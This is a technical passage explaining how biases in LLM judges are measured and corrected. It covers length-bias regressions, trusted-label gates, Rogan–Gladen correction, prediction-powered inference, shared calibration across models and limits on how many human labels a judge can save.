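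A pool contained 30 answers, exactly five of them free of errors. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, which makes 870 verdicts per pool. The researchers then ranked the answers with and without a covariate for the extra clauses and checked how many of the five error-free answers came out in the top five. These are the results for ten of the fifteen judges:

| Judge | Pools | Estimated $c$ | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
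|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
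| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Correcting the verdicts of five cheaper judges raised their recall by between 0.20 and 0.32. Individually, only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant (p = 0.010 and 0.016). The other three judges had five pools or fewer, too few for the test to reach the usual threshold whatever the result. The average gain across all five judges, 0.24, was also significant. In a second set of answers, about Python and algorithms, correcting Llama's verdicts raised recall from 0.46 to 0.72.

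More verdicts from the same judge didn't fix the uncorrected ranking, which settled on the wrong five answers. Having the judge compare answers in both orders and taking the majority verdict didn't help either. A much simpler method than the full model ranks the answers normally, then subtracts the part of their scores that length predicts. Both methods had an average recall of 0.85, which isn't surprising because they make the same assumption about quality and length.

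The assumption held because the researchers built it into the experiment. The experiment shows that the correction can recover a ranking when elaboration adds nothing of value, which may not be true of real answers.

The stronger judges gained almost nothing from correction, but this is weak evidence that they are unbiased. Seven of them ranked the top five perfectly without it, so they had no room to improve. A judge can have a noticeable preference for length and still rank an answer with six true statements above one with several errors. The samples were also very small, with one pool each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and three for each of the other four.

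*Judging the Judges* tested LLM judges on 50 pairs, each with an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the longer answer exceeded its share for the shorter one by 40 percentage points, which is a reason for caution about that model in particular. GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −4 points. The size of the preference thus depends on the judge as well as its general ability.

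In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench and found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length. GPT-4o mini's correlation was only 0.010, even though it always chose the more elaborate answer when Xu and colleagues tested it on answers with equal content. A raw correlation mixes the judge's bias with any link between length and quality in the data, so a value near zero doesn't rule out bias.

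GPT-4o mini penalized obvious filler, however, so Xu and colleagues used the presence of elaborating clauses as their covariate instead of word count. The model also always chose an answer with Markdown formatting over a plain one with the same content.

### Showing the same content at two lengths

One remedy is to give the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The two versions share one quality, which cancels when the judge compares them:

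$$\theta - \theta + c\,(x_{\text{long}} - x_{\text{short}}) + \kappa = c\,(x_{\text{long}} - x_{\text{short}}) + \kappa$$

We can measure $\kappa$ by swapping the order of the answers, so the comparison measures $c$ directly. Suppose we write a long version of answer B, and the judge prefers it to the short one 62% of the time. Then $c = 0.5$. Answer A's apparent lead over the short version of B was 1, so its lead in quality is 0.5. At equal length, A should therefore win 62% of the time, which means none of the three rows in the earlier table was right.

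Xu and colleagues tested this design with four open-weight judges. They analyzed the same verdicts twice, once giving every version its own quality and once giving both versions of an answer a shared quality. The table shows how strongly the verdicts favored the best value of $c$ over the worst one within a distance of 1:

| Answers, each in two versions | Separate qualities | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|
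| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

Even the smallest set strongly distinguishes the two values, since a difference of 10.8 nats makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable under one fit as under the other. A strong prior can still distort the estimate. With 40 answers, a weak penalty on quality moved the coefficient by 0.09 on average, and a penalty 25 times stronger moved it by 0.66. This is ordinary shrinkage, which an analyst can reduce by weakening the penalty or collecting more data.

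The design requires the two versions to be equal in quality. Xu and colleagues could guarantee this because they added empty clauses to a fixed list of statements. Real answers have to be rewritten, which can change other features too. When Reber and colleagues applied their double-rewriting method to reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from differences in content.

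A coefficient estimated from rewritten pairs may also not apply to ordinary answers. A judge could have a coefficient of 0.5 for empty elaboration but respond quite differently to the extra examples or headings that make real answers longer. The rewritten pairs should therefore differ in ways similar to the answers that the evaluator wants to rank. The randomized trials that Arena's operators hoped to run could apply this design to formatting.

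Another option is to remove the differences in length before the judge sees the answers. If $x_i = x_j$, the term $c\,(x_i - x_j)$ is zero whatever the value of $c$. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* did this by requiring every summary to be about a tenth as long as its article. Only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts and 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's came within 10% of the requested word count, so a program counted the words and sent each summary back until it fit.

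With the limit in place, the longer summary won 57% of the decided comparisons, down from 74%. Winning summaries were about one word longer than losing ones on average, down from 13 or 14. The limit requires no assumption about how length affects the judge, but it changes the task to writing at a fixed length, so a model gets no credit for being good at choosing the right length.

### Testing the correction on a few trusted labels

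The other remedy is to check whether the correction helps before using it. The evaluator collects trusted verdicts on a few pairs, from people or a stronger judge, and compares them with the corrected and uncorrected rankings. The evaluator applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. Xu and colleagues call this a trusted-anchor gate.

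They tested it with five judges and 60 pools, drawing the trusted labels at random 100 times for each pool. That gives 6,000 decisions for each number of labels:

| Trusted labels | Correction on when it should help | Correction on when it should stay off | Recall when length is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions | 0.67 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 0.76 |
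| 60 | 51% | 0 | 0.74 |

With ten or more labels, the test never turned on the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the 6,000 decisions came from only 60 pools. Xu and colleagues put the upper limit at 6% of pools, with 95% confidence.

The test is much less reliable at turning the correction on. Even with 40 labels, it missed 41% of the cases where the correction would have helped. Recall was 0.76, about halfway between the cheaper judges' average of 0.61 without the correction and 0.85 with it always on. A developer who uses this test will miss many improvements but has a low risk of removing real quality.

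At July 2026 prices, 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as GPT-4o mini's own verdicts on a pool. The cost per pool is small if the same decision applies to many pools. Xu and colleagues calculate that this would cost far less than using GPT-5.1 for everything, with a recall of 0.89 compared with 0.93. But the 0.89 is the recall with the correction on, and the correction often stays off because of the test.

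The trusted labels must also be free of the bias being measured. If they come from a stronger judge that also favors elaboration, they will make the bias look like quality. The result applies only to the judge, feature and kind of task tested. Creative writing might need a new set of labels even if the correction worked for factual questions.

Adding judges without trusted labels raises a similar problem. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden factors that several judges' scores have in common, such as quality and a shared preference for long answers. It reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. By default, it treats the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality. If all the judges valued length more than accuracy, that factor could be length, and the paper suggests using a small set of human ratings where the default may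 fail.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply to AlpacaEval and Arena because they give each model a single strength across many answers of different lengths. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states that, in general, the weights have a unique solution if no covariate can be reconstructed from the record of who competed with whom. Length usually meets this condition because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt.

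The estimate still depends on the assumption that a model's longer answers aren't also its better ones. What follows is an inference from the formulas, not a result that Xu and colleagues prove. Suppose the quality of a model's answers rises by $g$ for every unit of extra length. For a length difference $d$, and leaving out AlpacaEval's tanh and instruction term, the sum is

$$\theta_m - \theta_b + c\,d + g\,d = \theta_m - \theta_b + (c + g)\,d$$

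The regression estimates $c + g$, where $c$ is the judge's length bias and $g$ is the link between length and quality. An estimate of 0.9 could mean $c = 0.9$ and $g = 0$, or $c = 0.3$ and $g = 0.6$, and both would produce the same verdicts. In the second case, setting the length difference to zero would remove twice as much real quality as bias.

The same trade-off as in the theorem applies among the answers of a single model. AlpacaEval and Arena get a definite number because their formulas leave out $g$, which amounts to assuming it is zero. This assumption is weaker than the one in Xu and colleagues' prior, because it allows good models to write longer answers than bad ones, as long as each model's better answers aren't also longer. The truncation attack on AlpacaEval exploited the assumption by giving $g$ an extreme value.

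The theorem applies in full to any feature that is the same in all of a model's answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest that adding more features to the regression could handle other biases. That could work for a bias toward lists, which appear in only some of a model's answers. It can't work for self-preference if there is only one judge, because the judge wrote either all of a model's answers or none of them. The regression would count any self-preference as part of the model's strength.

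Using several judges makes this feature vary. Dubois and colleagues tried it on a small scale and found that Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. Much of this gain came from Mistral Large being more lenient than GPT-4 Turbo toward every model it compared with the baseline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate also rose when Mistral Large was the judge, from 19.3% to 28.9%, which is almost the same increase on the logistic scale (0.53, against 0.54 for Mistral Large). Claude 3 Opus and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained less (0.29 and 0.19), so Mistral Large may also have favored its own answers slightly.

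## How can a small set of human labels correct a benchmark score?

A developer can ask people to label a few hundred answers, compare their labels with the judge's verdicts, and use the judge's errors to correct its score on thousands of unlabeled answers. This method treats verdicts swayed by length or tone simply as errors, so unlike length control, it doesn't require anyone to list the judge's biases in advance.

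The answers with human labels form the calibration set, and the rest, which have only the judge's verdicts, form the test set. Bridge uses human labels to estimate a weight for each feature, and Xu and colleagues use them to decide whether to apply a length correction. The methods below instead correct the average score and leave the individual verdicts unchanged.

### Why the raw score differs from the true accuracy

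Suppose a judge labels each answer good or bad. Its sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that it labels good, and its specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it labels bad. In a pairwise benchmark, "good" can mean that people prefer the evaluated model's answer, in which case the true accuracy is the human win rate.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model that gets 50 of 100 answers right. The judge approves 45 of the 50 good answers and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so the raw score is 60%. Here is the same judge with models of different accuracy:

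| True accuracy | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 60% |
| 60% | 54 | 12 | 66% |
| 75% | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 90% |

The judge maps true accuracies from 0% to 100% onto scores from 30% to 90%. Models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% therefore appear only 6 points apart. The raw score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it. At 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the raw score is correct.

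Collecting more verdicts makes the raw score more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", the level at which researchers are most likely to skip a correction. One plausible reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias toward one system looks statistically significant.

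### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If $\theta$ is the true accuracy, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the expected raw score is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term is the share of good answers that the judge approves, and the second is the share of bad answers that it wrongly approves. Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

$$p = (1 - q_0) + (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta$$

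This is a straight line. It starts at $1 - q_0$, the score of a model that is always wrong, and its slope is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{J}$$

In the example, J is 0.6, so a raw score of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%. The 6-point gap becomes 6 / 0.6, or 10 points.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The formula fails if J is zero, because the judge then approves good and bad answers equally often. For example, a judge that approves everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so every model scores 100%.

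A corrected score can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If the judge in the example happened to approve only 25% of a weak model's answers, the formula would return −8%. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0% and 100%.

They tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini judging six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. In each of 100 trials, they used a random tenth of the votes for calibration and estimated each model's win rate on the rest. The correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

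### Two sources of uncertainty

The intervals are so wide because the calibration set adds uncertainty of its own. The developer doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity and has to estimate them from a limited number of human labels. With $n$ answers in the test set and $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

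The first term in the brackets comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. Because of the factor in front, halving J would double the margin of error even if nothing else changed.

Suppose the judge in the example scores 1,000 test answers, and people label 100 good and 100 bad answers. The corrected score is then 50%, plus or minus about 10 points at 95% confidence. Three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so even unlimited judge verdicts would reduce the margin only to 9 points.

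Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points with this judge, a raw score of 30% and an unlimited test set. This case is unusually easy because the judge would give a raw score of 30% to a model that is always wrong, so the corrected score is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. Their formula gives a width of 13 points with 100 labels of each kind and just under 10 with 200 of each, so they may mean 200 of each kind. At a raw score of 60%, the same precision would take about 640 labels.

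Dividing the labels unevenly can help. If the judge makes few errors, the best ratio of bad to good answers in the calibration set is approximately

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten good and ten bad answers to get rough error rates, then labeling the rest in the ratio the formula gives. For the judge in the example and a raw score of 30%, that ratio is four bad answers for every good one.

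The developer could also ignore the judge and have people label a random sample of the test answers. At an accuracy of 50%, this takes about 384 labels for a 10-point interval, fewer than the 640 that Rogan–Gladen needs. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for their method to be the better use of labels. At 90%, their method is better for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%.

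None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, which they found easier to judge, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough. Labels from an earlier evaluation can still make Rogan–Gladen worthwhile with a weaker judge, because reusing them costs nothing.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen uses the human labels only to measure error rates. If the labeled answers are a random sample of the model's output, this wastes information, because the share that people approve is itself an estimate of the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference starts from that human average and adjusts it:

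$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human label in the calibration set, $\hat{p}_{\text{test}}$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$ are the shares of answers that the judge approves in the test and calibration sets, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the adjustment.

Suppose people approve 46 of 100 labeled answers. The judge approves 56 of the same 100 and 60% of the test answers. The 4-point difference suggests that the labeled answers were a little worse than usual, so the human average is probably too low. With $\lambda = 1$, we add all 4 points, and the estimate rises to 50%. The judge approves too many answers in both sets, so that error cancels out when we subtract one rate from the other.

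The basic method sets $\lambda$ to 1. An improved version, PPI++, chooses the value that minimizes the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this value is essentially the slope of a regression that predicts the human label from the judge's verdict. In the original example, the judge approved 60 answers, of which 45 were good, and rejected 40, of which 5 were good. The chance that an answer is good is therefore 75% after an approval and 12.5% after a rejection. The slope is the difference, 0.625, which makes the estimate 48.5%. (If the test set isn't much larger than the calibration set, the best weight is somewhat smaller.)

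When the judge is no better than chance, the slope is zero and PPI++ returns the average of the human labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen would divide by a J close to zero.

The regression doesn't have to be a straight line. If a judge gives ratings from 1 to 5, the step from 4 to 5 may mean much more to people than the step from 1 to 2. In simulations of this situation, a straight line still gave valid intervals, but Chen and colleagues got narrower ones by fitting a curve or estimating a separate human average for each rating.

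### How much precision each method gives

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples from the same source, even basic prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ reaches the lowest possible variance when labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no. The following margins come from their formulas and the one for Rogan–Gladen, for the judge in the example, a true accuracy of 50%, 200 human labels and a very large test set:

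| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

Rogan–Gladen intervals get wider relative to PPI++ intervals as the judge gets less accurate. In a simulation where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, they were about ten times as wide.

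Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with 414 to 494 battles per pair. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, had estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. Confidence intervals around the raw score were narrower, but for several combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

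Even a 27-point interval is too wide to rank these models. Claude's true win rate was 52.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 49.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no correction based on fewer than 50 labels could show which pair was more evenly matched.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) gives a more encouraging example from product search. The benchmark measures how many of the top four results are relevant to a shopper's query. With 30 human-labeled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, roughly what 48 human-labeled queries would have given. Those verdicts cost $946. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts cost $79 and reduced the standard error to 3.86. Judging 3,000 queries worked almost as well as judging 60,000, because beyond 3,000 nearly all the uncertainty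 comes from the 30 human labels.

### When calibration and test data differ

Prediction-powered inference is unbiased if the calibration set is a random sample of the answers the developer wants to score. Reused labels may not meet this condition, because they may cover answers from a weaker model or answers to harder questions.

Lee and colleagues point out that the basic prediction-powered estimate requires the judge's average error to be the same in both sets, while Rogan–Gladen requires only the same sensitivity and specificity. The average error changes with the share of good answers, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

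Suppose the test answers are 50% good, but only 25% of the calibration answers are. The judge in the example approves 60% of the test answers and 45% of the calibration answers. With large samples, the estimates are:

| Method | Estimate (true accuracy 50%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% |
| Human average in the calibration set | 25% |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | 40% |
| PPI++ | 32% |
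| Rogan–Gladen | 50% |

PPI++ does worse than the basic version here because it relies more on the human average, which comes from the wrong set of answers. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of this kind of shift, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

The prediction-powered formula can work with old labels if we change $\lambda$ to $1/J$, because the judge's approval rate rises by only 10 × J points when accuracy rises by 10. In the example, $\lambda$ is then 1.67 and the estimate is 25 + 1.67 × 15, or 50%. But Fiedler (2026) proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula with this weight is identical to Rogan–Gladen, so it has the same wide intervals. The advantage of PPI++ comes from having labels for the model under evaluation.

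Errors in the human labels can also bias the corrected score. A developer who treats those labels as the truth measures the judge's agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy. Suppose the annotators mislabel 10% of answers, independently of the judge's errors, and half the calibration answers are good. The judge in the example will then appear to have a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.64. If the developer uses these rates for a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate will be 75%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the judge's true error rates when the annotators' error rates are known, but the method assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. If the same confidently stated mistakes mislead both the annotators and the judge, the correction won't detect them.

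### Sharing one calibration set between models

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates. Measuring them once and applying them to every model on a leaderboard assumes that they are the same for every model. Fiedler studied what happens when a judge makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's.

Suppose the judge approves 90% of model B's good answers but only 80% of model A's, perhaps because A writes tersely. It rejects 70% of bad answers from both models. A is the better model, with 55% accuracy to B's 50%, but the raw scores are 57.5% for A and 60% for B. A developer who has labels only for B corrects both scores with B's error rates and gets 45.8% for A and 50% for B, which still puts A about 4 points behind.

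In general, the error in A's corrected score is

$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the differences in sensitivity and specificity between A and B. The smaller J is, the more the division magnifies any mismatch.

When the correction uses the same error rates for two models, the estimated gap between them is the raw gap divided by J. If J is positive, the correction never changes which model is ahead. It can restore the true size of the gap if the error rates really are equal, but if the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, it will usually widen that model's lead.

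A judge's error rate can easily differ between models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe an extreme case in which a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. One model gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 5 more. The first model scores 90% because it disagrees with the judge 10 times, while the second scores 95% because it disagrees only 5 times. Among models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right, this grading exactly reverses the ranking.

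### The MMLU-Pro case study

Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key can stand in for human labels. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each question and the model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, then decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

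A random third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for testing, out of 1,290 questions in mathematics and 717 in biology. For shared calibration, Fiedler estimated the error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were an established model with existing labels and Gemma a new competitor without any. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The gaps below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

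| Subject and judge | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

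With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen in biology, when Gemma was actually almost five points ahead. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so the result looked conclusive. The judge had approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma gave it an estimated accuracy of 24%, when its true accuracy was 77%.

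Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but required twice as many labels. Because J was so low for Gemma, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals but did not correct the overestimate, and three of the four PPI++ intervals in biology missed the true gap. All the biology results rest on one random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set could have caused these errors. Fiedler also tested law and engineering, where all the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap.

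Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with a confidence interval for the difference. In biology, this check would have clearly revealed the problem, since the intervals for the difference were far from zero. In mathematics, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into an apparently significant lead for Qwen. The check also requires labels for both models, which offsets much of the labeling that shared calibration avoids. Developers save labels only when they keep using the same judge on models that have already passed the check.

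### Judges with bounded error and adaptively collected votes

With very few labels, even separate calibration can produce implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. For example, if the judge catches 18 of 20 failures, the default 75% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 78% to 94%. The method then finds the failure rate that best fits all the labels and verdicts while keeping the error rates within their plausible range.

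More labels automatically tighten the range. If the true rate lies outside the range, the estimate is biased, but Shen and colleagues accept that risk in exchange for lower variance. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

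Arena votes raise a separate problem because the site doesn't choose pairs of models at random. It can show close rivals and new models more often, depending on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) weights each vote by one divided by the probability that the site would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance. Without these weights, the strengths in a Bradley–Terry model could depend on which pairs the site showed more often, even with unlimited votes.

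Their method, PP-Rank, then adds an LLM judge's predictions on prompts that nobody has voted on, and uses the human votes to correct those predictions. Each pair of models has its own $\lambda$, so the method can rely on the judge for some pairs and mostly ignore it for others. More precision would help, since in October 2026 the plausible ranks of the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29.

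A good judge also lets the site collect fewer random comparisons and choose more cheap ones, which cut costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments. But Sargent and colleagues prove that some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect, because the judge's errors on a pair can't be corrected if people stop voting on it.

### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues derived a limit on what any unbiased correction can achieve with yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels for the evaluated model. The judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

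$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

For the judge in the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6, so 200 labels combined with the judge's scores give at most the precision of 320 labels alone. Needing only a tenth as many labels would require a correlation of about 0.95. PPI++ reaches the limit when the test set is large, so no other formula of this kind can do better.

The paper's best-known result is that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels. This limit applies most clearly when a new model may be stronger than the judge and judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

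The limit applies even when the judge usually agrees with people. Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge wrongly rejects 5 good answers and wrongly approves 5 bad ones. It agrees with people on 90 answers and its raw score is exactly right, but $\rho^2$ is only 0.2, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 125 labels alone. The judge approves half of the bad answers, so its verdicts are little help in identifying the cases that matter most. The developer also needs labels to find out that the errors cancel.

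The factor of two doesn't strictly apply to a close contest between two models, because a win rate of 50% is lower than most judges' agreement with people and so fails the condition. But the correlation formula still holds. By that formula, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often in such a contest must agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to double the value of their labels.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two, and often far below on MMLU, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, but not for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

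The savings can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the upper limit on the savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

Arawjo suggests using a judge for this purpose only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. A $\rho^2$ of 0.4 corresponds to a factor of at most 1.67. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

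A developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels by choosing which answers people rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the judge rate every answer and people rate a sample, which includes a larger share of the kinds of answer for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Because the developer sets the chance that each answer gets a human rating, the estimate can account for the uneven sampling. It remains valid even if the model that predicts human ratings from the judge's ratings is wrong. Kim also gives formulas for the number of human and LLM ratings needed to detect a difference of a given size, so a team can work out whether it can afford the comparison before collecting labels.

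## Can the individual verdicts be corrected instead?

Some methods for correcting individual verdicts bring them closer to human choices. However, many of the largest reported gains come from tests in which the misleading feature always accompanies the wrong answer, so a judge could also score well by overcorrecting.

A win rate can be right even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini usually chose the answer shown first on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to an even split. But tests on individual questions found a significant position effect on 24 of the 29, so effects in opposite directions must have largely canceled out.

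Wrong verdicts that cancel out in the average do little harm to a leaderboard, but they matter when a developer uses the judge to choose which of several answers a user sees, or to label better and worse answers for preference training. In training, each wrong verdict pushes the model toward the worse answer, and if the errors tend to favor a feature such as length, the model learns to produce more of it.

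### Regressing reward scores on length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of reward models, which developers often use to label training data. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

The method works as follows:

1. Collect the scores and character counts of a large batch of answers.
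2. At each length, fit a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The fitted value, $\hat{r}$, is the typical score at that length.
3. Repeat the fit several times with less weight on answers far from the line, so that outliers have little influence.
4. When comparing two answers, subtract the difference in typical scores from the difference in actual scores.

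Suppose a long answer scores 2.6 and a short one 2.0, while the typical scores at those lengths are 1.9 and 1.0. The long answer leads by 0.6, but length alone predicts a lead of 0.9, so the corrected lead is −0.3 and the short answer wins.

The method requires no human labels, and processing 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one CPU. AlpacaEval's length control can't easily replace it, because that regression requires data on which model wrote each answer and which instruction it answered.

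Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 ordinary pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The best version of local regression raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for subtracting a fixed amount per character, though a few reward models lost up to about a point. With local regression, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

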